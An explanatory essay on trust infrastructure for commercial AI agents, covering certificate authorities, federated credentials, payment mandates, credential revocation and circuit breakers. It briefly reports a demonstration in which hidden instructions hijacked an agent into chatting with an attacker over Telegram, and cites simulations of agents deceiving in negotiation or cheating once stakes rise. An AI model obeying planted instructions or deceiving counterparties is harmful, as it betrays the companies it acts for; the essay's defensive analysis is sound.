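When a browser opens a secure page, the website presents a certificate, a credential that ties a public key to a domain name such as example.com. A certificate authority has signed the certificate. The browser comes with a list of accepted authorities and checks the signature offline.

There has never been a single authority for the web. In 2011 browsers accepted about 600, and any of them could vouch for any website, as the EU's cybersecurity agency explains in ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*. The owner of a site could choose the most careful authority in the world and gain little, since an attacker could get a false certificate from the most careless. If each authority has an independent chance *p* of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach among *N* is

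1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* at only 0.1% and 600 authorities, this comes to 45%.

The most spectacular failure was that of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the breach for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the protected part on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew of and believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed one for Google's domains, which attackers used for weeks to impersonate Google to about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. The public learned of it only on 28 August.

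The intruder had taken over all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar kept most of its logs on those same servers, and the intruder had tampered with them. Investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more, and some might have looked identical to genuine ones. Browser makers therefore had to remove DigiNotar from their lists, which also invalidated its honest customers' certificates, and the company went bankrupt. It had passed a yearly independent audit, but investigators found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus software.

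The online check did prove useful here. On 1 September DigiNotar changed its OCSP service, which in effect revoked all the remaining rogue certificates, including those that nobody had found. Investigators also used the service's records to count the victims, and found queries about the false Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. An authority that keeps such records can also learn a great deal about the people who rely on it.

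A single authority for agents would give attackers one target instead of 600, but removing it after a breach would halt everyone's business. ENISA raised this concern about Comodo, an authority that had roughly a quarter of the market and had suffered a similar attack a few months before DigiNotar. ENISA suggested that authorities of that size may be too large to fail. Let's Encrypt now has more than twice the market share Comodo had then.

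### Watching the authorities

The web's main response was Certificate Transparency, a system in which an authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return a signed promise to include it. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack such promises. The logs' structure lets outsiders detect whether an operator has deleted or altered an entry, and domain owners can watch for certificates they never requested. Google could have spotted a logged certificate for its own domains within days instead of weeks. Logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if someone monitors them.

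Companies could also log agents' credentials publicly, as is done for websites, but an agent's credential reveals more than a website's. A public log might show competitors how many purchasing agents a manufacturer runs and what each may spend. An authority could log only a fingerprint of each credential, but then the manufacturer could not recognise a false credential issued in its name. Logging the principal's name but not the agent's permissions might be a workable compromise.

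Browser makers also decide which authorities count. Each large one runs a root programme, a set of rules that an authority must follow to stay on the browser's list. Let's Encrypt's pause in May 2026 happened because some of the certificates that link its own keys lacked a field required by a policy for such programmes, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). It had to revoke and replace those certificates, although nobody had attacked it. Let's Encrypt's *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) describes an even smaller lapse. Chrome required authorities to state in their published policies, by 15 June, that they complied with its latest rules. Let's Encrypt knew of the deadline but missed it, and filed a public incident report on itself.

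This discipline works because a certificate that browsers reject is nearly useless, so even the largest authority has to follow the browser makers' rules. The web's decentralised system of authorities therefore depends on a handful of companies that issue few of the certificates themselves.

### Why agents have no Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt showed that an authority can issue certificates at enormous scale for free. A website's software requests a certificate for a domain, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random value to place on the site or in the domain's public records. If the value appears there, Let's Encrypt takes this as proof that the applicant controls the domain and signs the certificate. ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the share of web connections using encryption rose from under 30% to around 80% in about five years. At the start, no browser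 had Let's Encrypt on its list of trusted authorities. IdenTrust, an established authority, signed Let's Encrypt's own certificate so that browsers that accepted IdenTrust would also accept Let's Encrypt.

Reid and colleagues consider this the closest model for agents and find that no equivalent exists. The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no issuer is trusted widely enough to make the credentials meaningful. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control. People who run agents on their own machines have no obvious issuer, and nobody can compel them to get credentials. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to bring the parties together, but note that none has taken on the task.

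They also cite the lack of a funding model, which seems the least serious obstacle. Let's Encrypt had no precedent for its arrangement with IdenTrust either, and it started with five sponsors. A bigger difference between websites and agents is that every website already had a unique name, and software could test who controlled it. Agents could borrow their principals' domain names, and an automated issuer could then certify that an agent belongs to whoever controls a certain domain. That would help the supplier recognise the same counterparty next time. It would not show that the domain belongs to a real manufacturer or that the agent is authorised to spend €50,000, and a fraudster can register a hundred domains in an afternoon. An issuer that vouched for those things would again have to examine companies, and somebody would have to pay for that work.

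Also, no small group of companies controls the software agents use to connect with each other, whereas a few browser makers could push nearly every website to adopt certificates.

Central authorities do work within narrower limits. South recommends that a company's internal services leave decisions about access to one dedicated authorisation server, which suits a single organisation but may fall short between organisations. South also warns that vendors could each develop their own identity system for agents, forcing companies to connect to them one by one. Payments may come closest to having a central authority that works across organisations. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, where some customers of two large banks can authorise an agent to buy for them. The merchant, its bank and the customer's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. The banks and merchants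 had already agreed to Mastercard's rules, so it did not have to persuade them to accept a new authority.

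## Agreements arranged in advance between organisations

Organisations outside the payments business can likewise agree in advance on how their agents will deal with one another. The manufacturer and the foreign supplier could sign a contract, or both could join a scheme that neither runs.

### What the parties settle beforehand

Reid and colleagues divide such an arrangement into two layers. The agreement layer holds what the organisations promise one another, including who is liable and how they settle disputes. The infrastructure layer is the technology through which their agents interact, such as message formats, identity systems and monitoring. In the procurement case, the two layers might look like this:

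| Subject | Agreement layer | Infrastructure layer |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Which authorities count | Software refuses agents that lack a credential from one of them |
| Terms | "Delivery" means arrival at the buyer's warehouse, not dispatch | Every order has a delivery field in a fixed format |
| Spending | Orders above €50,000 need a human signature | The ordering system rejects larger orders without one |
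| Logging | Both companies keep records for five years | Each company's software signs a record of what its agent did |
| Liability | The supplier pays for a recall if it ships an unapproved part | The records show which part the agents agreed on |
| Disputes | A named arbitrator decides, and either side may cancel within 24 hours | The system holds each order for 24 hours before it becomes final |

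Software can enforce a format millions of times a day, but it can't check whether both companies mean the same thing by "delivery". A contract can define the word, but it doesn't stop a bad order from going out, and its remedies work only as fast as people do. The signed records connect the software to the contract, because a company that has signed an account of what its agent did will find it hard to give the arbitrator a different account later.

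### Counting the agreements

If every pair among *n* organisations signs its own agreement, they need

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

agreements, or 499,500 for 1,000 organisations. With a common rulebook each organisation joins once, which makes 1,000 accessions. If the organisations instead form *g* federations, groups that accept one another's credentials under shared rules, and every pair of federations recognises each other, the total is

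*n* + *g*(*g* − 1)/2

With 20 federations, that comes to 1,190.

The first figure is too high, since most companies never deal with most others. If an average organisation has *k* partners, *n* organisations need *nk*/2 bilateral agreements, or 15,000 for 1,000 organisations with 30 partners each. The rulebook takes one agreement per organisation, so it still requires fewer whenever *k* is above 2. But the number of agreements is a crude measure of effort, because two companies can tailor a contract to their business, while a rulebook for 1,000 members has to be a compromise.

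Even so, separate arrangements are a burden. Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues describe the problem in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards. In their example, a manufacturer's agent checks stock at many suppliers and would have to register with each one, because each runs its own access system. They propose that agents instead carry signed claims, which a supplier can check without registration. Each supplier must still decide whose signatures to trust, but a federation can make that decision once for all its members.

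A single rulebook requires fewer signatures than 20 federations. Organisations may still prefer several federations because industries and countries need different rules, and because the operator of a single scheme would have power over everyone. Federations can also join a higher-level federation, which cuts the total number of links to *n* + *g*, or 1,020, but reintroduces a central body above them.

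Agent commerce seems likely to have several schemes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. A week later, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that a group including Walmart, Shopify and Stripe was developing another. Some operators have begun to link schemes. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes one such effort by the three payment companies.

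### From trust anchor to agent

OpenID Federation is a standard for the technical infrastructure that supports a common rulebook. It became final in February 2026 as *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In May the same group published *OpenID Federation 1.1* (2026), which describes the general mechanism separately from its use in particular login protocols and adds no new functions.

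At the top of a federation stands a trust anchor, a third party whose main job is to issue signed statements about others. Below it are member organisations, and below them the systems they run. The standard works with any application protocol, so one of those systems could be an agent. Suppose an electronics trade association operates the anchor, and the manufacturer and the supplier are both members. When the purchasing agent contacts the supplier, the supplier's software collects four statements:

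1. The agent's statement about itself, which contains its public key and names the manufacturer as its superior.
2. The manufacturer's statement about the agent.
3. The association's statement about the manufacturer.
4. The association's statement about itself.

The supplier obtained the association's public key earlier through a separate secure channel, and uses it to check statements 4 and 3. Statement 3 contains the manufacturer's key, which the supplier uses to check statement 2. Statement 2 contains the agent's key, which it uses to check statement 1. Every statement has an expiry date, so the chain is valid only until the earliest date.

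The association and the manufacturer can also attach policies, which combine much as limits do in a delegation chain. No member can loosen a rule set above it, and a contradiction between two levels makes the whole chain invalid. The standard's examples restrict technical settings such as signature algorithms, but a federation could also define settings for product categories. It could also recognise "trust marks", which are signed statements that a member meets certain requirements. A mark might show that the supplier holds a licence to sell regulated components in a given market, which would help establish which rules apply but not whether a particular part is lawful there.

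This design largely avoids the bottleneck. In the standard's sample statement, the Norwegian education federation Feide vouches for the university NTNU for one week. An anchor with 1,000 members that renewed its statements weekly would sign one about every ten minutes, however many deals the members' agents made. The agent can attach the full chain to its message, so the supplier need not contact anyone. The anchor's key is still worth stealing, because a thief could use it to admit members of their own. But a supplier chooses which anchors to accept, whereas on the web any authority on a browser's list could vouch for any site.

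Research and academic federations have used this kind of mechanism for over a decade, according to Hedberg and colleagues. In April 2025, developers met in Stockholm to test 14 implementations of the standard. INDIGO IAM's *OpenID Federation 1.0*, documentation for an access system used in scientific computing, explains how a service can accept an application it has never dealt with before without manual registration. Agents need something close to this, but a university login carries much less risk than a €50,000 order. The chain proves membership in the federation, but Hedberg and colleagues leave confidence based on past performance largely outside the standard's scope.

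### A mandate the agent carries

Membership does not show that anyone wanted a particular purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that evidence. In the current version, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies, a user signs a mandate that sets limits, and the agent later presents it with the purchase. The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concern a limited-edition gold sneaker for at most $200 from one named shop. If the user is away when the agent buys, the process runs as follows:

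1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one listing acceptable items and shops, the other limiting the payment.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so a copy is useless to a thief.
3. The agent finds the sneaker for $199, and the shop signs the basket.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the basket, so nobody can attach the payment to different goods.
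5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the limit (19,900 ≤ 20,000 cents) and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the basket against the permitted items. Its payment processor confirms that payment and basket belong together, and both return signed receipts.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from hijacking an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires conventional software to do the checks. The sample mandates expire after one hour. A hijacked agent could still overpay for the sneaker, but only up to $200.

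A mandate can also set a total budget for repeated purchases. Somebody then has to keep a running total of the spending, like the shared counter a company needs when many agents draw on one budget. But each mandate has its own counter, so one user's purchases don't delay another's.

The user and the shop need no contract with each other, but AP2 still depends on earlier arrangements. The shop must know whose signatures to accept, either through credentials issued to users or a list of trusted agent providers. AP2 also leaves the dispute procedure to others. Its mandates and receipts can show what each side approved, but a card network's rules or a contract must determine who pays. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes a companion protocol that would verify delivery, hold money in escrow and hand over disputes. AP2 does not yet cover agents passing their mandates to other agents, which a manufacturer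 with several purchasing agents might well need.

Adoption is at an early stage. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in April 2026. In late July, Lumar (2026), a website-analysis company that tracks such standards, classed AP2 as in early pilots and found no verified production use by third parties. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, a similar specification, is an open-source draft at version 0.1 that Mastercard intends to work on other payment networks too. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agent purchases have reached real deployments, but that companies hesitate when the stakes are high. His organisation develops the standards he recommends as the remedy, but the hesitation he describes is consistent with the surveys of businesses from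 the same year.

### Parties and parts that nobody foresaw

If two agents share no trust anchor, the supplier's software finds no valid chain, so the agreement gives the supplier no basis for trusting the other agent. The safe response is to refuse, but the supplier then loses business. A supplier could instead let any agent register automatically, but South warns that open registration fills a system with anonymous clients.

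Members can also act outside an agreement without noticing. Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate escape" for cases where a counterparty gets an agent to continue on a channel that the agreement does not govern. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, hidden instructions made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and answer an attacker's bot over Telegram. A company can reduce this risk by letting its agent connect only to listed services.

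The regulated component shows a different gap, because a standing contract could list only the approved substitutes that the parties thought of when they signed. AP2 sensibly lets a merchant that cannot tell whether a basket satisfies the mandate return an error, so that the user comes back to approve the purchase in person. Every unforeseen case then needs a human reviewer. With 100 deals a minute, 2% unforeseen cases and two-minute reviews, an average of four reviewers must be busy at once. In a supply disruption the share might jump to 30%, and the company would suddenly need 60 reviewers. Agreements made in advance are therefore likely to leave more cases uncovered just when many orders are urgent.

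### One word with two meanings

Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" for agents that share a vocabulary but interpret it differently. One agent might take a field called "deadline" to mean the day the goods leave the supplier, while another takes it to mean the day they reach the buyer. Each fills in the field correctly by its own reading, so neither log shows an error, and the companies notice the mismatch only when the production line stops. An attacker could also exploit the ambiguity.

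AP2's documentation, for example, defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but the sample value beside the definition is 100.50. Strict software would at least reject that value. The total budget is more dangerous because its definition gives no unit. One company could read the sample value, 1000.00, as $1,000 and another as $10, and the misread budget could go through. The documentation also gives two labels for the same type of mandate, "mandate.checkout" and "mandate.checkout.1". That mistake should do less harm because software must match the label exactly and would refuse the purchase.

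A fixed message format does not solve the problem, because the companies can interpret the same field differently. Reid and colleagues recommend shared definitions, joint tests and a structured acknowledgement of the terms from both agents before they commit. The acknowledgement helps only if it is more specific than the original message. If both agents confirm "deadline: 12 December", their messages match even though the companies mean different things. Confirming that "the goods reach the buyer's warehouse by 17:00 on 12 December" makes a misunderstanding much less likely.

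Claims about compliance are harder to specify. In an example from Diaconu and colleagues, a European financial agent presents an American institution with proof of compliance with EU data protection law. The institution can verify the signature but must still work out whether that compliance satisfies its own rules.

### When the limit changes halfway

An agent's spending authority can change while it is still negotiating. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Because the seller did nothing wrong, the buyer can only turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

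The simplest fix is to check the limit again immediately before committing. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period, although a buyer in a supply disruption may not want to wait 24 hours for an order to become final. Short-lived mandates also help, because an outdated limit expires with the mandate that contains it. AP2 recommends the shortest period that allows the agent to finish its task, but an agent that negotiates for three days needs either a three-day mandate or a user to renew a shorter one.

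The scheme's own rules may change too. AP2 puts a version number in every mandate, and software must reject a version it doesn't recognise, so two agents cannot apply different formats without detecting it. Commercial terms need a similar provision. An agreement can state that the rules in force at the start of a negotiation apply until it ends. This protects whoever relied on those rules, but it also keeps a faulty rule in force for longer. If the rules in force at signing apply instead, both agents have to check them again before they commit.

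### Strangers who share a rulebook

Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf object that agreements require stable relationships, which agents often lack. OpenID Federation weakens this objection because two members that have never dealt with each other can start doing so within seconds. Joining takes longer. A supplier that the agent finds in the morning may need days to prove its identity to the trade association, and by then the manufacturer will have bought elsewhere. Agreements can therefore work even when agents change partners rapidly, provided the membership changes slowly.

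The terms don't have to stay fixed either. Let *R* be the set of deals the rulebook permits, *B* those the buyer would accept and *V* those the seller (the vendor) would accept. The agents may settle on any deal *t* for which

*t* ∈ *R* ∩ *B* ∩ *V*

Suppose the buyer will pay up to €50,000 and wait up to ten days, while the seller wants at least €44,000 and needs at least seven days. They can agree on any price and time within those ranges that the rulebook allows. If the seller needs 12 days, no deal is possible. Neither side has to reveal its limits, since each company's software can check the final offer against its own limits and the common rules.

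Most of the evidence that software can negotiate such terms comes from deals with people, such as those that Pactum's and HappyRobot's agents make. HappyRobot's agents also arrange bookings and schedules by phone and email. These deals show that companies will let software make offers on their behalf. They provide less evidence about two agents bargaining with each other, which Reid and colleagues consider a near-term extension of Pactum's system.

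A negotiation could turn out differently if the other side also uses an agent. Reid and colleagues point to simulations in which agents bargained in bad faith, and warn that an agent might misstate its position, or behave well until the stakes are highest and then cheat. It could also exploit a weakness in the other agent, and if many companies used the same negotiating software, the same weakness might work against all of them. A rulebook can forbid deception and name an arbitrator, but the victim has to notice the deception before it can seek arbitration. A company that wants to try negotiation between agents could start with terms it can still undo, such as delivery dates on orders that either side may cancel.

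## Withdrawing permission and halting agents

If the manufacturer discovers that its purchasing agent is ordering the wrong component, it can immediately withdraw the agent's credential in its own records. But suppliers will keep accepting the agent's orders until they learn of the withdrawal, and a fast agent can place many orders in that time.

The manufacturer may also have to honour those orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but that at common law a principal who has presented an agent as authorised stays bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and has not heard of the withdrawal. The company that revokes an agent's authority can therefore bear the losses if the revocation is slow.

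### How much an agent can still do

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares credentials to the copies of data that processor cores keep close at hand. When one core changes the original, the other copies are out of date until something corrects them. In the same way, a credential is a copy of a permission that may no longer exist. If an agent performs *v* operations per unit of time, the number it can complete after its permission ends depends on how the news reaches those who accept the credential:

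- **Broadcast.** The authority notifies everyone who accepts the credential. If the notice takes a time Δ to arrive, the agent can complete at most *v*Δ operations.
- **Expiry.** The authority sends no notice and lets the credential lapse at the end of its time-to-live, *T*. In the worst case it withdraws permission just after issuing the credential, and the agent can complete *vT* operations.
- **Counting.** Each credential covers only *n* operations, after which the agent must ask for a new one and the authority refuses. The agent can complete at most *n* operations, however fast it works.

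Parakhin simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time:

| Method | Setting | Bound | Operations after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Δ = 5 ticks | *v*Δ | 500 |
| Expiry | *T* = 60 ticks | *vT* | 6,000 |
| Counting | *n* = 50 | *n* | 50 |

Parakhin works for Okta, which sells identity services, and the figures come only from a simulation. The simulated agent worked at a constant speed, so the results were almost bound to match the formulas. They confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real networks.

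Counting also loses its advantage when agents are slow. Parakhin simulated a bank with ten agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. Counting allowed about 32 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 30 for expiry and 15 for broadcast.

The bounds limit how many operations an agent can still perform, but not how much harm those operations can do. Parakhin points out that a hostile agent could use its last *n* operations to do the most damage possible. If each operation is an order for €50,000, a limit of 50 still allows €2.5 million of unwanted purchases. Revocation also cannot erase from an agent's memory the customer records it has already read.

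### Less damage means more traffic

Parakhin expresses the cost of counting as a share of operations: with *n* = 50, 2% of them require a trip to the authority, and with *n* = 10, 10% do. The following arithmetic is an addition to that analysis. An agent at speed *v* uses up *n* operations in a time *n*/*v*, so it must return to the authority *v*/*n* times per unit of time. Multiplying the damage bound by this load gives

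*n* × (*v*/*n*) = *v*

At a given speed, halving the possible damage doubles the traffic, both with counting and with expiry. With expiry, the bound is *vT* and the agent renews its credential 1/*T* times per unit of time. In Parakhin's simulation, counting cut the damage 120-fold compared with expiry, but the agent with counted credentials would have to return twice per tick instead of once every 60 ticks, which is 120 times as often. Expiry after half a tick would have achieved the same bound with the same traffic.

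Counting helps mainly because the bound still holds if the agent speeds up. If an attacker hijacks an agent and runs it ten times as fast, the bound under expiry rises tenfold, while *n* stays the same. But a slow agent could hold a counted credential for months. A credential can have both limits, so that the agent completes at most *n* or *vT* operations, whichever is smaller.

The traffic could become a bottleneck mainly where agents make huge numbers of small requests. If 10,000 agents each perform 100 operations a second with *n* = 50, the authority receives 20,000 requests a second, somewhat more than Let's Encrypt's own servers received at the peak of its online checks. With *n* = 1, every operation needs an online check and the load is a million requests a second. But a purchasing agent that places one order a minute would contact the authority only every five minutes with *n* = 5,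 so an authority could easily keep tight control over large purchases. *SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, describes the same trade-off between short-lived credentials, which burden their issuers, and long-lived ones, which delay revocation.

Broadcast avoids this trade-off because it creates traffic only when the authority withdraws permission. But *v*Δ bounds the damage only if the notice arrives, and if the authority waits for every recipient to confirm, a single offline machine can delay the whole process. It therefore makes sense both to broadcast withdrawals and to limit each credential by time or count, in case the broadcast fails.

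### Who keeps the count

A hijacked agent can't be trusted to count its own operations. If suppliers count instead, each sees only the orders it receives. If 30 suppliers accept the same credential and count separately, an agent limited to 50 operations can carry out 1,500.

The remedies and their drawbacks are the same as for a budget that many agents share. Dividing 50 operations among 30 suppliers leaves one or two for each, and a shared counter adds another check that every supplier must make before accepting an order.

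*STAR* (2026) proposes a cleverer method for a group of services that share a limit of *K* uses per time window. The user numbers each request. A hash function, which turns any input into a repeatable but random-looking number, combines the request number, the user's identity and the time to select one service. That service passes the encrypted request to a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, which confirms that the number is below *K*. Anyone who reuses a number is sent to the same service, which could recognise the repeat without contacting the others. The method suits interchangeable servers, but not a manufacturer that needs a part from one particular supplier.

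Agents can also get around a limit by copying themselves. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two modified successors. If each inherits the full budget, together they can spend 200 units without either exceeding its own limit. The paper proposes a ledger that divides the remaining budget among the successors and retires the original in the same step. Somebody must run that ledger, and every protected operation must pass a check against it.

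The principal, here the manufacturer, may be the best party to count the agent's orders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and the agent never sees them. The manufacturer could run such an intermediary and use it both to count every order and to cut the agent off. It has good reason to, since it may be liable for orders placed after it withdraws permission. This arrangement protects suppliers from a hijacked agent but not from a dishonest manufacturer.

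### Withdrawing one link in a chain

Withdrawal becomes harder when agents delegate to other agents. One can draw the delegations as a graph *G*, with a point for each agent and an arrow from whoever grants permission to whoever receives it. Let reach(*G*) be everyone that a path of arrows connects to the original principal. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, argue that withdrawing a single delegation *e* should stop exactly

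reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents whose only paths to the principal ran through *e*. Two simple rules fail to identify them correctly, as small examples show. In both examples, the manufacturer M withdraws the delegation from agent A to agent C.

| | A shared agent | A foreign descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations | M → A, M → B, A → C, B → C, C → D | M → A, A → C, C → D, where D belongs to another company |
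| Agents reachable before | A, B, C, D | A, C, D |
| Agents reachable after | A, B, C, D | A |
| Should stop | None | C and D |
| Simple rule | Stop C and everything below it | Stop C and everything below it in the same company |
| Result | The rule wrongly stops C and D | The rule wrongly leaves D active |

In the first example, C might be a price-comparison agent that both the purchasing and the maintenance agents use. Stopping it because purchasing no longer needs it would needlessly disrupt maintenance. In the second, D keeps placing orders that its principal no longer wants.

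Withdrawing several permissions together can also halt agents that no single withdrawal would halt. If the manufacturer removes both A → C and B → C in the first example, C and D should stop. A program that checks each removal separately leaves both running, because neither removal alone would stop any agent. In tests on random graphs, checking removals separately left at least one agent running that should have stopped in about 21% of batches.

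Liu and colleagues tested how often the simple rules fail by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. They built the workflows in LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. Thirteen of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one source of permission, and eight contained an agent shared across organisations. On average, stopping everything below the withdrawn link was too broad for 47% of delegations, and stopping only the same organisation's agents was too narrow for 62%. Because the researchers designed the workflows themselves, these percentages don't show how common the problem is in practice. But the team also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of these contained an agent with several incoming links.

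VERA lets another company check the result without asking a central service. Each organisation signs a list of the delegations its agents have accepted, which prevents anyone from hiding a surviving path, and the federation signs a list of all agents that hold the permission. With 2,000 agents, checking the evidence takes about half a second, and a company needs to do it only once per withdrawal. However, the federation has to keep its list current, and the evidence reveals a good deal about who works with whom.

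The formula assumes that one valid path is enough, so it doesn't fit a policy that requires two managers to approve. The biggest gap is in the delivery of withdrawal notices. VERA calculates who should stop from the withdrawals that the checking company has seen, so if a notice arrives late or someone suppresses it, the company will draw a correct conclusion from outdated information.

### Delivered but not enforced

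In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested eight gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools and allow or refuse each call. Two receivers each passed withdrawal notices on to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers confirmed that they had stored the notice, but 112 of the next 225 calls (49.78%) still wrote files or database entries. The percentage reflects how the researchers divided the calls between gateways and is not an estimate of how often withdrawals fail. The test shows that a sender can have proof of delivery while half the gateways still allow calls that should be refused.

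Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore propose a stricter test of whether a withdrawal is complete. The test covers only the gateways on a fixed list. Each of them must confirm that it is enforcing the withdrawal, and a separate check must find that no forbidden action took effect during a set period.

Even a properly enforced withdrawal may not stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller cancels a task, revokes the credential and sees the agent's program exit, but a remote worker can still act on a message the agent had already placed in another system's queue. Under the paper's protocol, each provider sets a point after which it refuses anything based on the old permission, and accounts for whatever it accepted earlier. The providers then reconcile messages that were in transit between them. If evidence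 is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never turns it into a success. A provider that supplies no evidence therefore prevents anyone from certifying that the work has stopped.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of agents, recommends that an answer about a credential's status should include its source, when that source observed the status and how fresh the answer is, because news of a withdrawal may pass through several databases and caches. A supplier could then accept an hour-old answer for a box of screws but demand a new one for a €50,000 order.

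These advances make it easier to tell whether a withdrawal has worked, but they can't deliver notice of it to a disconnected gateway, so expiry or counting is still needed as a backstop. The problem is worse between strangers. Reid and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to announce a credential's withdrawal without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check the credential. Current decentralised systems rely on rapid expiry instead, which suits long-running agents poorly.

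### Slowing agents down

Some controls limit damage without anyone deciding which agent or action is at fault. A rate limit caps *v*. If a supplier accepts at most ten orders a minute from one customer and notice of a withdrawal takes five minutes, it will accept no more than 50 unwanted orders. Limits approved in advance usually come from the agent's principal, but a supplier can impose a rate limit on an agent it knows nothing about. The limit should apply to the principal, not to each agent, because otherwise an attacker could use a hundred agents to place a thousand orders a minute. A low limit also blocks honest customers when a shortage makes them order more than usual, so setting it requires judgement.

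A cooling-off period leaves the speed alone but delays the moment when an order becomes final. The manufacturer can undo a mistake if

time to notice + time to cancel < cooling-off period

If each order stays pending for 24 hours, an agent that places one order a minute has up to 1,440 orders pending at once, and suppliers must reserve stock for all of them. The method is useless for shared data, because a recipient can't return what it has already read.

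Delays can also stabilise a market in which every agent behaves sensibly. Reid and colleagues imagine an insurer that lowers its price slightly. Thousands of consumers' agents switch to it at once, so it raises its price, and they all move to the next cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. Reviewing individual purchases would reveal nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction to give sellers and regulators time to respond.

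### Circuit breakers and the Flash Crash

A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when an overall measure, such as a price or the number of customers switching, crosses a threshold. Stock markets have the most experience with them. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the SEC and the US futures regulator, the CFTC. At 2:32 pm, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago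 Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

The five-second pause was long enough to break the loop between the programs and give buyers time to return, but it covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier. The fall was too small to trigger the existing circuit breaker for the entire stock market.

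US regulators then tightened the rules. All exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. A separate rule keeps each share's price within a band around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

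Reid and colleagues recommend that circuit breakers for agents respond in stages, from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system, and that the thresholds be kept secret so that agents can't exploit them. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which lets traders plan for a halt. Secrecy would make it harder for companies to tell whether a marketplace's operator had paused trading fairly.

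### Why nobody can stop agents everywhere

A company can halt its own agents without anyone else's agreement, but the halt takes time. If a company's central system could stop every agent's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, an agent performing 100 operations a second could still complete 3,500 operations before it stopped. The order would also apply only inside that company, so it wouldn't recall work that an agent had already passed to another company.

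When agents and the services they use belong to many companies, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads between them. Operators would have to halt activity on several platforms at once, and Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought them together to arrange this. The legal protection for a platform that interrupted everyone's business is also unclear. A platform that halts trading by mistake might face claims from thousands of customers, so it has a reason to delay a halt.

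The law provides little guidance on halting agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but it does not specify who may order a suspension. No American instrument specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

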